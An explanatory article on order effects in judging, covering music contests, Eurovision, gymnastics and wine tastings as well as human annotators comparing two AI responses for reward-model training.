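# Serial position effects in expert judging and in comparing two AI responses

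## Order effects in judging and the annotator's task

An order effect, also called a serial position effect, is a change in a judgement caused by an item's place in a sequence rather than its quality. Psychologists have looked for it in judgements of pianists, skaters, wines, essays and job applicants. It also matters when people compare two answers from AI chatbots, because developers use those comparisons to train and rank their systems.

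The piano contest of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels shows how such an effect can be detected. The organisers draw lots to set the playing order, according to the competition's *The competition proceedings*. Until 1991 the jury ranked all twelve finalists, who played two an evening over six evenings. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) reports the results of eleven of these contests. Of the 44 pianists who finished in the top four, 16 had played on the first three evenings and 28 on the last three. If the evening made no difference, each half would have about 22, and chance would typically shift that number by about three. The actual shift was six, which is only suggestive on its own. However, the figures come from a 1996 analysis by Flôres and Ginsburgh, *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, whose formal tests found a statistically significant link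 between the day a candidate played and their final rank.

The gap is informative because a lottery sets the playing order. The draw takes no account of talent, so over many contests the strong pianists should be spread evenly across the week. Ginsburgh and van Ours relied on this in *Expert opinion and compensation*. The playing order was unrelated to ability but related to the results, so they could study whether a high rank helps a pianist's career independently of talent.

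Scores that rise with starting position are weak evidence of an order effect unless the order was drawn at random. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) therefore treats figure skating's two segments separately. The first has a drawn order, while the second has a seeded order in which later starters tend to be better, so scores would rise even if the judges were perfectly fair.

Drawing the performance order at random rules out talent as the explanation for an order effect, but the judges may still not be the cause. By the last evening of the Brussels competition, the orchestra has played the compulsory new concerto ten times, and it may accompany the last two soloists better. Order effects in judging are easier to study with written responses, because a response contains the same words wherever it appears.

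### Early, late and next to what

A primacy effect is an advantage for early items, especially the first, and a recency effect is an advantage for late items, especially the last. Both can occur in the same sequence, in which case the middle items do worst.

Two other effects depend on the previous item and can occur anywhere in the sequence. A contrast effect makes an item look worse after a good one and better after a poor one, so a decent essay gets a lower mark if the teacher has just read a brilliant one. Assimilation has the opposite effect. It pulls a judgement towards the previous one, so the decent essay gets a higher mark.

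To tell assimilation from contrast, Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, correlated each score with the same judge's previous score. A positive correlation points to assimilation and a negative one to contrast. When all rounds of a diving final were pooled, the correlations were positive. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, so neighbouring scores tended to be similar for reasons unrelated to the judging. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the results showed a contrast effect instead.

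Researchers use the words "primacy" and "recency" for both memory and preference. For instance, *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) defines a primacy effect as either better memory for the first item or a liking for it. People usually recall the beginning and end of a list best, but that doesn't mean they prefer those items.

Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, measured both recall and ratings. Their 80 students read four pieces of information about a person and rated that person, either after every piece or only once at the end. Recall was U-shaped however they rated, with the first and last pieces remembered best. Among students who rated at every step, the latest piece affected the rating most, while those who rated once gave slightly more weight to the early pieces. How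 well students remembered a piece was at most weakly related to how much it affected their ratings.

This finding may not carry over to contests, because the four pieces of information all described one person, whereas pianists compete with each other. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues point out in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* that forming an overall impression of one thing is a different task from evaluating several.

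### When the judge has to commit

The students' ratings also depended on when they had to give them, and judging procedures differ in this timing too. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) distinguishes two procedures. In step-by-step scoring, the judge scores each item before seeing the next, like a teacher who grades each essay before picking up another. In an end-of-sequence choice, the judge sees everything before scoring or choosing, like someone who views five flats on a Saturday and decides that evening which to rent. Flat-hunting was one of the experiences that drew Bruine de Bruin to the subject, according to BioEd Online's *Compete last finish first*.

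Real procedures can fall in between. Ginsburgh and Weyers note that the Brussels jurors enter their grades at the end of each evening, after two pianists, and cannot change them after hearing the others. Monday's grades therefore constrain the grades for the rest of the week.

Bruine de Bruin found similar order effects in the Eurovision Song Contest whether or not judges waited until the end to give their scores, although one might expect order to matter more when they wait, since only then do they have to remember the early performers. She suggests that judges form an impression of each performer as they go, regardless of when they write down a score. Psychologists call this an "online" judgement, as opposed to one put together from memory afterwards. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) credit the distinction to Hastie and Park.

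When comparing studies, it is still worth checking when each one asked for a judgement. Studies of how the order of evidence affects legal judgements have conflicting findings. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado suspect that this is partly because some studies ask for a verdict after each piece of evidence and others only at the end.

### What an annotator does

An annotator is a person who judges AI responses for a company or research group. In the basic task, the annotator reads a prompt (what the user asked) and two responses to it, then picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with a record of which one the annotator preferred.

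Many projects ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators first rated each response from one to five on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then chose among six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote their reasons. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. The vendor sent each task to three to five annotators.

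The forced choice detects differences that the ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. These are also the pairs where an order effect can most easily change the choice, because there is little difference in quality to outweigh it.

An annotator who only chooses between two responses is making an end-of-sequence choice with the shortest possible sequence. Rating each response before choosing makes the task more like step-by-step scoring, but not identical to it, because the annotator can read both responses before rating either.

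### From choices to scores

Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts how much people will like the response, expressed as a single number. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into strength scores. If response A has strength $s_A$ and response B has strength $s_B$, then

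$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two responses' strengths. If the strengths are equal, each response has a 50% chance. The stronger response has a 73% chance if it leads by one unit and an 88% chance if it leads by two.

To rank chatbots, analysts give each chatbot one strength and look for the set of strengths that makes the recorded choices most probable. In a reward model, each response gets its own strength, which a neural network computes from the text. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the preference pairs:

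$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the score the reward model gives a response. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two units above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the order is reversed. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty. After many thousands of adjustments, the scores come to track whatever made annotators choose as they did.

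Both formulas use only the identity of the winner and the loser, not which response the annotator saw first. If annotators tend to favour the second response and one chatbot appears second more often than its rivals, that chatbot will look stronger than it is. *OSCAR* (2026), which adds a term for position to a model of this type, warns against relabelling every preferred response as "A", since this permanently erases the record of where each response appeared.

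Assigning positions at random solves part of the problem. Bruine de Bruin says of contests that a random draw gives everyone the same chance of a good slot but doesn't reduce the advantage of having it. Similarly, random assignment favours no chatbot on average, but order still makes some individual verdicts wrong. Suppose that order alone is worth one unit of strength, which would be a very large effect. A chatbot that should win 73% of its comparisons then wins 88% from the favoured position and 50% from the other, or 69% overall. The ranking stays the same, but the measured gap between the chatbots is smaller than the true gap.

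Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question a more basic assumption of training on human choices, that annotators hold a preference and the task captures it. One check they propose is order consistency, which tests whether a preference changes with the order of presentation. A verdict that depends on which response came first is at best weak evidence about the responses.

### Two positions and no middle

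A piano jury has to hear the finalists in their running order, but an annotator can read two responses in any order. Presentation order can therefore differ from reading order. Presentation order is where the interface puts each response, first or second, left or right. Reading order is the order in which the annotator reads them.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, which recorded their path through the text. In 54% of trials, annotators went back to the prompt or one of the responses. Among those who went back, 74% returned last to the response they went on to choose. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's gaze by webcam as they compared side-by-side responses and also saw a lot of back-and-forth movement.

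The 74% could reflect a strong recency effect, in which annotators prefer a response because they read it last, or annotators could be making up their minds and then taking one more look at their favourite. De Langis and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that annotators were making a final check before submitting. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as with the seeded skaters, the order was not random. Researchers can randomise presentation order, which makes a preference for one position easy to interpret. But annotators choose their own reading order, and that choice may be a result of the preference it seems to explain.

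Having only two items also changes what primacy and recency mean. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, define them as favouring the first or last option, respectively, over those in the middle. Both effects can occur at once with five wines, but two responses have no middle, and any gain for the first is a loss for the second. The overall lean is therefore a single number, the share of choices that go to the first response minus the share that go to the second, provided that position is unrelated to quality. A positive number is a primacy effect and a negative number is a recency effect.

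In the NVIDIA data, annotators preferred Response 1 in 36.5% of tasks and Response 2 in 41.6%, and their ratings for the rest were even on average. The difference, Response 1 minus Response 2, is −5.1 percentage points, in the direction of recency. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but the figures cannot separate these explanations. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where researchers randomised the positions, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Randomising alone does not guarantee an even split, because a general preference for the second response would still push its share above 50%. But the split would also be even if some annotators favoured the first response and others favoured the second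 equally strongly.

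## Music, song, talent and skating contests with a drawn running order

A contest that draws lots for its running order is a natural experiment, because chance assigns the places. Researchers have used such draws to look for order effects among pianists, pop singers, skaters and gymnasts. Most have found an advantage for those who perform later, but it is usually small, and some careful studies have found none.

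### Pianists in Brussels

The Brussels piano results in the previous section came from Flôres and Ginsburgh's *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*. Their data covered 1951, the year of the first contest, to 1993, according to *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*, an article on a musician's website. In *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001), Glejser and Heyndels analysed all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found strong evidence of bias in the rankings.

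Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, report that in those results, finalists who played later in the week ranked higher on average, and the second finalist of an evening did better than the first.

The orchestra's growing familiarity with the new concerto is unlikely to explain the difference within an evening, since the orchestra can hardly improve much between two soloists on the same night. The jurors also hear both pianists before they commit to either grade. The second pianist may still benefit from a livelier audience.

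The competition's scoring rules offer little protection against an order effect. *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making* (Bindas, Kontek and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that the Brussels contest and the Chopin Competition in Warsaw have used in some form. If a juror's score is too far from the jury's average for that pianist, the organisers move it closer. This limits the influence of an eccentric or dishonest juror. But if the whole jury scores late pianists a little too generously, the average is also too high, and the correction leaves the error in place.

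### What a high rank does for a career

Ginsburgh and van Ours tested whether a high rank itself helps a pianist's career, apart from the pianist's talent. They used the playing order as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects rank but is unrelated to talent.

The logic is easiest to follow with two groups and invented numbers. Divide the finalists into those who drew early places and those who drew late ones. Since lots made the division, the groups should be equally talented on average. Suppose the late group ranks 1.5 places higher, and that over the following years its members make three more recordings each. If talent doesn't explain those recordings, the higher rank is the obvious candidate, and the value of a place follows by division:

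$$\text{value of one place} = \frac{\text{late group's lead in recordings}}{\text{late group's lead in rank}} = \frac{3}{1.5} = 2$$

The usual way to test whether a pianist's contest ranking affects their career has two stages. The first predicts each pianist's rank from the playing order alone. The second tests whether pianists with a better predicted rank have more successful careers. The predicted rank depends on the random draw and not on the pianist's ability, so a link with later success suggests that the ranking itself matters.

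In their working paper *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), Ginsburgh and van Ours conclude that high scores affect later success. Haan and colleagues point out that a jury's errors therefore have a lasting effect on musicians' careers. A pianist drawn to play on Monday may still be at a disadvantage years later.

The method works whether late pianists rank higher because the jury favours them or because they play better on the night, as long as the draw affects careers only through the ranking. That condition could fail if concert agents mostly attend the last evenings, or if an agent in the hall hires a pianist for that night's playing regardless of the jury's verdict. The sample is also small, with 132 pianists from eleven contests of twelve finalists each, and playing order explains only part of their ranking, so any estimate of how much a higher rank helps a career will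 be imprecise.

### Eurovision before and after 1975

In the Eurovision Song Contest, each country enters one song and votes on the others. A draw decided the running order until 2012. Since 2013, producers have chosen the order to make the show more spectacular (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017, *Order effects in the results of song contests*). Later contests are therefore much less useful for measuring the effect of running order, because producers may put the songs they expect to do well in particular positions.

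Bruine de Bruin compared two scoring procedures within the same contest. Before 1975, judges gave all their scores at the end. The organisers then switched to scoring after each song because, according to BioEd Online, it made better television. Late acts had an advantage under both systems, which fits her view that judges form impressions song by song, perhaps by noticing what each new act has that the earlier ones lacked.

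The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the voting method changed too. According to Haan and colleagues, each juror voted for one favourite song in 1974, while from 1975 each juror rated every song from one to five. They also describe a break of about five minutes after the last song in which the juries could decide on their votes, so jurors who had rated the songs one at a time may have had a chance to reconsider.

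Haan and colleagues measured the size of the effect in 758 entries from 1957 to 1997. The number of songs varied from year to year, so they converted each song's place in the running order to a scale from 0 for the first to 1 for the last:

$$\text{appearance} = \frac{i-1}{n-1}$$

$i$ is the song's place in the running order and $n$ is the number of songs. They converted the final ranking the same way, with 0 for the winner, and then estimated how it changed with the running order, allowing for how well each country usually did, whether it was the host, and whether the act was a man, a woman, a duo or a group.

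The slope was −0.124, so in a 20-song contest the last song finished about 2.3 places higher than a similar song near the start. Hosting the contest raised a country's finish by about two places, and being the United Kingdom raised it by about five and a half.

The opening song was an exception and did about as well as the last one, but the second song had no such advantage. Eurovision therefore had a primacy effect for only the first song and a gradual advantage for late songs, and the worst position was near the beginning but not first.

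### Juries and the public

Haan and colleagues tested whether experts resist order effects better than television viewers, using the national finals in which countries choose their Eurovision song. Juries decided 44 of these finals and telephone votes decided 26. In a final with 11 songs, performing last instead of first was worth about 2.5 places when the public voted. For juries, the figure calculated from the same regression is about 0.6 places.

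Juries had often heard the songs before, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the order effect was just as large in 17 other finals where the public had already seen the songs in a semi-final.

Comparing the juries with the public calls for caution for other reasons too. They judged different contests, and nine of the 26 telephone votes took place in the United Kingdom. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that countries chose their own voting method, and those that let the public decide may differ in other ways. National broadcasters also ran their own finals without strict common rules, although Haan and colleagues treat the running order as random there too.

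Not all the judges described as "experts" were experts. A 1966 Eurovision rule required juries to represent the public, though they could include some specialists in popular music. From 1988 the rules barred people with an interest in the music industry from the juries.

The contests from 2009 to 2012 allow a better comparison because almost every country used both a telephone vote and a jury of five music professionals, and the organisers published the two results separately. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya compared how juries and the public ranked the same 101 entries. The correlation between performing later and getting a better result was 0.21 for the public and 0.14 for the juries. Only the public's correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

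The juries' correlation of 0.14 is weaker evidence of an order effect, mainly because the sample is small. Because running order and ranking are on the same scale, this correlation means that the last of 25 acts finishes, on average, more than three places above the first. That is at least as large as the effect in the older Eurovision data. With only 101 entries, though, the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.33, which is too wide to confirm an order effect among professionals or rule out a substantial one.

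The professional juries ranked the songs at a dress rehearsal, while the public voted on the live show. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing the running order at the rehearsal, so that an act with a bad position for the juries has a good one for the public.

### Scorecards at New Wave

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya had far more data on New Wave, a three-day international contest for young pop singers. The running order is drawn by lot. The 10 to 15 judges hold up cards with their scores immediately after each song, so the scoring is purely step-by-step.

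Across 576 results from 2005 to 2016, later singers ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.19. There were 16 singers a day on average, so singing last instead of first corresponded to a rank nearly three places higher. In 2013 the correlation was 0.62, which the researchers considered suspiciously strong. Without that year, the overall correlation was 0.15, still highly significant.

The first singer of the day has nobody to be compared with, and a low score for that singer alone could look like a general trend. But the effect remained when the researchers removed the first singers. They also checked whether it faded once the judges knew the contestants, and found it was about the same on all three days.

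### A skater's first draw

Figure skating judges also give their scores after each performance. Bruine de Bruin found that skaters who performed later in the World and European Championships received higher scores. She confirmed the result in 2006 with a larger dataset (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021, *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*).

The starting order is drawn by lot only in the first round. Skaters who do well start later in the second, so a link between starting order and scores in that round isn't by itself evidence of an order effect.

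Skaters who drew a late place in the first round scored higher in both rounds. Because the draw was random, an order effect is a much better explanation for this than talent. A late draw raises a skater's first score a little, which earns them a later start in the second round, and that may raise their score again. The judges may also expect more from a skater who did well in the first round.

However, the second-round result is not separate confirmation, because it involves the same skaters and the same draw. If the best skaters happened to draw late places in the first round, they would score higher in both rounds even without an order effect. The larger dataset is valuable mainly because more competitions make such a coincidence less likely.

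### Talent shows with a chosen order

On the *Idol* singing shows, viewers vote after hearing all the singers. Collins, McKenzie and Vaughan Williams (2019) report in *When is a talent contest not a talent contest?* that Page and Page (2010) found a clear advantage for late singers and a small one for the first singer.

Their measure compares how often the singer in each place in the running order is safe with how often that would happen by chance. If two of ten singers end up at the bottom of the vote, the singer in any given place should be safe 80% of the time. If singers in one place are safe 90% of the time, that place has an advantage of 10 percentage points.

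The main problem is that the producers choose the order. A spokesman for *American Idol* said the order depended on the tempo of the songs, according to Discover's *And the last shall be first*. Bruine de Bruin thought the producers also "put their favorites on later." If so, an advantage for late singers would reflect the producers' good judgement rather than an effect of singing late.

Collins and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying two dance shows, *Strictly Come Dancing* in Britain and *Dancing with the Stars* in the United States. Professional judges score each couple immediately after its dance, and most couples appear in several episodes. The researchers could therefore compare the same couple's scores when it danced early and when it danced late.

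Across 2,625 dances, the average score on a ten-point scale was about 0.6 points higher for couples who danced last than for those who danced first. The opening couple also seemed to have an advantage in the raw data, but this disappeared when the researchers compared each couple's scores with its own scores at other positions. The producers had therefore probably been opening the show with strong couples.

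Comparing a couple with itself controls for its general ability but not for its good and bad weeks. Producers might give a couple a late place in a week when its dance looks especially promising. Collins and colleagues doubt that this happened, partly because a statistical test on the survival data found no sign that couples' abilities were distorting the result. That test is weak evidence, though, because the survival measure assigns each couple the average result for its place rather than its own, so the test had little chance of detecting which couples were better.

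### Gymnasts and the missing effect

Gymnastics provides the most important negative results. After the 2004 Olympics, the sport introduced two scores. The difficulty score depends on which moves the gymnast performs. The execution score starts at ten, and a different panel deducts points for errors. Researchers look for an order effect in the execution score because it leaves more room for judgement.

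Despite the title of his paper, *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, Rotthoff (2015) did find an order bias, with scores rising over the course of the competition. He found no influence of the previous gymnast's performance on the next score, and so neither contrast nor assimilation. An earlier study of the 2004 Olympics had found assimilation, but the order in those data was not random.

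Rotthoff tested for order effects again in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (2020), using 1,239 routines from the 2013 World Championships. Gymnasts who competed later also had higher execution scores here, but this time the link disappeared once he controlled for the difficulty of their routines. He suggests that judges may have learned about the bias and corrected it, or that its absence was a coincidence.

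Another possibility is that gymnasts with harder routines tended to perform later, which would explain why the link disappeared once difficulty was taken into account. If the order had been truly random, early and late gymnasts would have attempted routines of similar difficulty, and accounting for it would have changed little. Rotthoff describes the starting positions as random, but Joustra and colleagues argue that coaches could still influence them in qualifying rounds like those he studied. Coaches have a motive to do so. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, report that judges avoid extreme scores early on and that gymnastics coaches exploit this by putting their best performer last.

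Joustra and colleagues avoided the problem by using only finals on individual apparatus, where the rules require a draw. Their data cover 18 major tournaments from 2009 to 2017, with about eight gymnasts in each final. They also checked that the draw had worked, and found that the average correlation between a gymnast's qualifying rank and starting place was zero across 180 finals.

In the 572 women's routines, each later place in the running order raised the execution score by 0.044 standard deviations, or about 0.3 between the first gymnast and the eighth. This is only 0.01 to 0.03 points per place, but medals can depend on smaller differences. In the beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Aly Raisman, who performed last, tied for third with Catalina Ponor, who performed second. Raisman took the bronze medal on her higher execution score.

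The 862 men's routines showed no significant effect, with an estimate of 0.006 standard deviations per place. As in Rotthoff's work, the previous gymnast's score made no difference for either sex.

Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's scores leave more room for bias because judges also assess artistry, including how well a floor routine fits its music. This is plausible, and if it is right, the effect should be concentrated in the beam and floor events, where the artistry deductions they describe apply. Their main estimate combines all four women's events, so it can't show whether the effect is concentrated in those two.

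The apparent difference between the sexes may also be due to chance, since the gap between the two estimates is 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.023. The men's data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.035 standard deviations per place, which is not far below the women's estimate.

More recent data make a large effect among men less likely. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, examined 580 appearances in men's finals from 2013 to 2024 and found no significant relation between starting order and final rank on any of the six apparatus. On the pommel horse, gymnasts in the second half of the order won more medals than those in the first, 23 against 13, but the researchers ran many tests, and one or two significant results would be expected by chance. On the rings, the first half won 22 medals and the second half 14. Five of the 12 competitions also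 appear in Joustra and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The following table puts the main results on a common scale. A positive number means that later performers did better.

| Contest | Who judged | Entries | Correlation between a later place and a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision, 1957–1997 (Haan and colleagues) | Juries | 758 | 0.12 |
| National finals (Haan and colleagues) | Public | 256 | 0.25 |
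| National finals (Haan and colleagues) | Juries | 492 | 0.06 |
| Eurovision, 2009–2012 (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya) | Public | 101 | 0.21 |
| Eurovision, 2009–2012 (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya) | Juries | 101 | 0.14 |
| New Wave, 2005–2016 (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya) | Juries | 576 | 0.19 |
| Women's gymnastics finals (Joustra and colleagues) | Judges | 572 | 0.10 |
| Men's gymnastics finals (Joustra and colleagues) | Judges | 862 | 0.01 |
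| Men's gymnastics finals (Chen and colleagues) | Judges | 580 | −0.04 |

The numbers for Haan and colleagues are regression slopes, which are close to correlations on their scale. Those for Joustra and colleagues are derived from the share of variation that order explains. The last row is an average over the six apparatus.

Even at the largest correlation, 0.25, running order accounts for only about 6% of the variation in results. The quality of the performance and the judges' tastes matter far more. Order can still decide who wins, because the best few performers are often nearly equal.

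### Do late performers really perform better?

Even with a random draw, late performers may score higher because they perform better, perhaps in front of a more excited audience. Data from more contests of the same kind would not solve this, since all the jurors in a contest hear the performers in the same order. Researchers would need to show different judges the same performances in different orders, for instance by using recordings.

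Several researchers acknowledge that the running order may affect the performances themselves. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya note that singers who watch their rivals may become more motivated. According to Discover, Bruine de Bruin accepted that people may perform better when they follow others.

Joustra and colleagues found that difficulty scores in gymnastics did not rise with starting order for either sex. This is some evidence against the objection that late performers learn from their rivals and adjust, for example by attempting a harder routine. Gymnasts plan and practise their routines long before the final, so they have little room to change them on the day.

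They could still perform the same routine better, for instance because they know what score they need. Joustra and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the women's results. The men had the same information and did not improve, but any benefit may have been cancelled out because they suffered more from the pressure. This explanation could fit almost any result, so the gymnastics data can't show whether it is correct.

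The objection is harder to reconcile with the results for Eurovision's opening song. Its performers have no earlier acts to learn from, and the audience hasn't warmed up yet. If those were the main influences, the opening song should do worst, but Haan and colleagues found that it did as well as the last one. Better performances could still explain some of the rise after the second song, though not the whole pattern.

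A livelier audience may also influence the judges directly. Collins and colleagues think excitement in the studio pushes up the dance judges' scores as the evening goes on, much as a football crowd can sway a referee. This would still be an order effect, because later dancers would score higher without dancing better.

The clearest test of whether judges grow more generous uses items that, unlike performers, can't warm up or learn from their rivals. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports an experiment in which people rated short stories in a random order over two weeks. The ratings became more positive over time, so judges can grow more generous even when what they are judging doesn't improve. The experiment lasted much longer than a contest evening, however, so it is little help in estimating how much of the rise at Eurovision or in Brussels comes from the judges.

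Bindas and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a music contest. They showed groups of 11 to 19 students eight landscape pictures for 30 seconds each, and the students scored them after seeing the last one. Forty minutes or five weeks later, the students scored the same pictures in a different order. Under some voting rules the group's ranking changed, and the researchers attribute this change to the order. But no group saw the pictures twice in the same order. People often give different scores when they judge the same thing again, so without that comparison the study can't establish how much of the change was due to order.

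In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted in blind tastings, so judges of unchanging items do not always favour the later ones.

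## Tastings: identical wines, whisky flights and blind-judged dishes

Tastings avoid the problem that late performers may perform better. Researchers can also serve people the same thing several times and ask which one they liked best, an experiment that would be impossible in a contest.

### One wine in every glass

Mantonakis and colleagues ran this experiment with 142 students and local residents in Ontario. The volunteers expected to taste several local wines made from one grape variety, such as Riesling. Instead, each person got two, three, four or five samples of the same wine, with the number chosen at random. A computer timed the tasting, allowing about 25 seconds for each sample and ten seconds between samples. It prompted them to name their favourite after the last sample, so this was an end-of-sequence choice.

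Identical wines isolate the effect of serving order because they don't differ in quality. With different wines, a researcher has to vary the order over many tasters to average out differences in quality. If order had no effect, about a fifth of tasters would prefer each of five identical samples, so any reliable departure from equal shares is an order effect. Identical responses are a useful test of annotators for the same reason.

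Using identical wines probably shows order effects at their strongest, since the samples don't differ in taste. The tasters also had to name a favourite, even if they had none. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, most consumers reported a preference between two samples meant to be identical. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues report in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizeable share do so even when they can say they have no preference.

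The first wine was more popular than the second or third in every group. In the groups with four or five samples, the last wine was also more popular than the two or three before it. Tasters who scored low on a wine-knowledge questionnaire mostly favoured the first wine, however many wines they tasted. More knowledgeable tasters favoured the first wine too, but in the longer sequences they also favoured the last. These comparisons by knowledge rest on about 13 to 24 people each, so their details are uncertain.

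### Two samples

The two-wine group is the closest match to a preference pair. About 70% of its 32 members chose the first wine. The paper reports a chi-square of 4.50, which measures departure from an even split and is consistent with 22 votes against 10. Because the group was so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 51% to 82%. If order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20.

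The paper also reports that primacy in this group was stronger among knowledgeable tasters, but the supporting figures contain an error. It gives a chi-square of 4.17 for 13 people. A 10–3 split would give 3.77, and the next possible split, 11–2, would give 6.23.

A much larger study gives a firmer estimate for two samples. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed a commercial test in which 8,000 people in American shopping malls chewed two gums for 12 minutes each, drinking water and waiting six minutes between them. They rated each gum as they chewed it and then said which they liked better. Each gum came first equally often, so differences between the gums should cancel out. The gum chewed first got 60.8% of the choices, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That is an advantage of about 0.44 units on the Bradley–Terry scale.

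The first gum's share was 63.4% when the gum was unwrapped and 58.2% when people could see the brand. Hunt suggests that a brand name gives people another basis for choosing when two products are hard to tell apart.

Older experiments that Hunt reviews support this. In 1956, Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskies that ranged from identical to very different. The preference for the whisky tasted first grew as the whiskies became more alike, and it was highly significant for the identical pair but not significant for the most different pair. Day (1969) found no order effect in 15 comparisons among six foods chosen to differ widely. The 70% figure for identical wines is therefore a poor guide to choices between clearly different items.

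There is also good evidence that the second sample sometimes has the advantage. Hunt cites a 1972 review of 247 tests that each compared two foods. The second food led by at least two percentage points in 115 tests, and the first did so in 60. Sampling error alone should favour each position about equally often. The review did not give the sample sizes, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

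### A favourite and its challengers

Mantonakis and colleagues propose a simple model to explain their results. The first wine becomes the favourite by default. The taster then compares each new wine with the current favourite, and the newcomer wins with a probability of 0.30. In a sequence of $n$ wines, the first must survive $n-1$ comparisons:

$$P(\text{first}) = 0.70^{\,n-1}$$

A later wine, in place $k$, must win one comparison and then survive the rest:

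$$P(k) = 0.30 \times 0.70^{\,n-k}$$

For example, the third of five wines ends up as the favourite only if the taster prefers it to the current favourite and then to each of the two later wines, so its probability is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 0.15. The table shows this probability for each wine.

| Number of wines | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
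| Three | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | | |
| Four | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | |
| Five | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The same rule produces primacy in short sequences and recency in long ones. The first wine's chance of winning falls with every wine added, because it must win another comparison. The last wine has to win only one, so its chance is always 0.30. That is far below an equal share with two wines, slightly below with three, and above with four or more. With five or more wines, the last is more likely to win than the first.

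The model's weak point is its assumption that a favourite is no harder to beat after beating several rivals. If tasters instead formed a random but fixed impression of each wine and kept the best, the fifth wine would win only 20% of the time, because it would have to beat the best of four.

To fit the data more closely, the researchers assumed that a favourite from third place remains the favourite after each later comparison with a probability of 0.75, and one from fourth place with a probability of 0.80. For five wines, the chances of being chosen, from first to last, become 0.24, 0.10, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.26. They report an almost perfect fit, except that the model predicts a small recency effect for knowledgeable tasters with three wines, which did not appear in the data.

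A good fit is weak evidence for the model here, because the researchers chose the probabilities after seeing the results. The 0.70 for two wines, for instance, is the value they observed. They also needed a separate explanation for the less knowledgeable tasters, who showed no recency effect, and suggest that these tasters compared the wines less persistently. The model can accommodate this. If each new wine beats the current favorite only 15% of the time, the first of five wines has a 52% chance of being chosen and the last has a 15% chance.

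*Guiding the consumer evaluation process and the probability of order-effects-in-choice* (Philp and Mantonakis, 2020) tested the explanation more directly in a follow-up experiment that guided tasters to judge wines either one at a time or in pairs. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that order effects appeared when the guidance matched a taster's usual method and weakened when it did not. This fits the model for experts, who usually compare wines in pairs. But the effects also weakened among novices told to compare in pairs, although the model implies that more comparison should help the last wine. Perhaps the unfamiliar method made both groups think harder.

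### Seven whiskies, six wines

Quigley-McBride and colleagues studied 136 whisky tastings at a shop in Wellington, New Zealand, between 2002 and 2013. Each tasting had about 30 people and usually seven whiskies. The tasters knew most of the whiskies on the list but not which glass held which. They voted for a favourite after tasting each one. They could then retaste any of them, in any order, before scoring them out of ten.

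The last whisky did best on both measures. Its average score was 8.59, against 8.16 for the middle one. The first whisky scored slightly higher than the second, but every whisky from the third onwards scored higher than the first. The model of favourites and challengers predicts a similar pattern for seven drinks. The first has a 12% chance of being chosen as the favourite and the second 5%, after which the chance rises steadily to 30% for the last.

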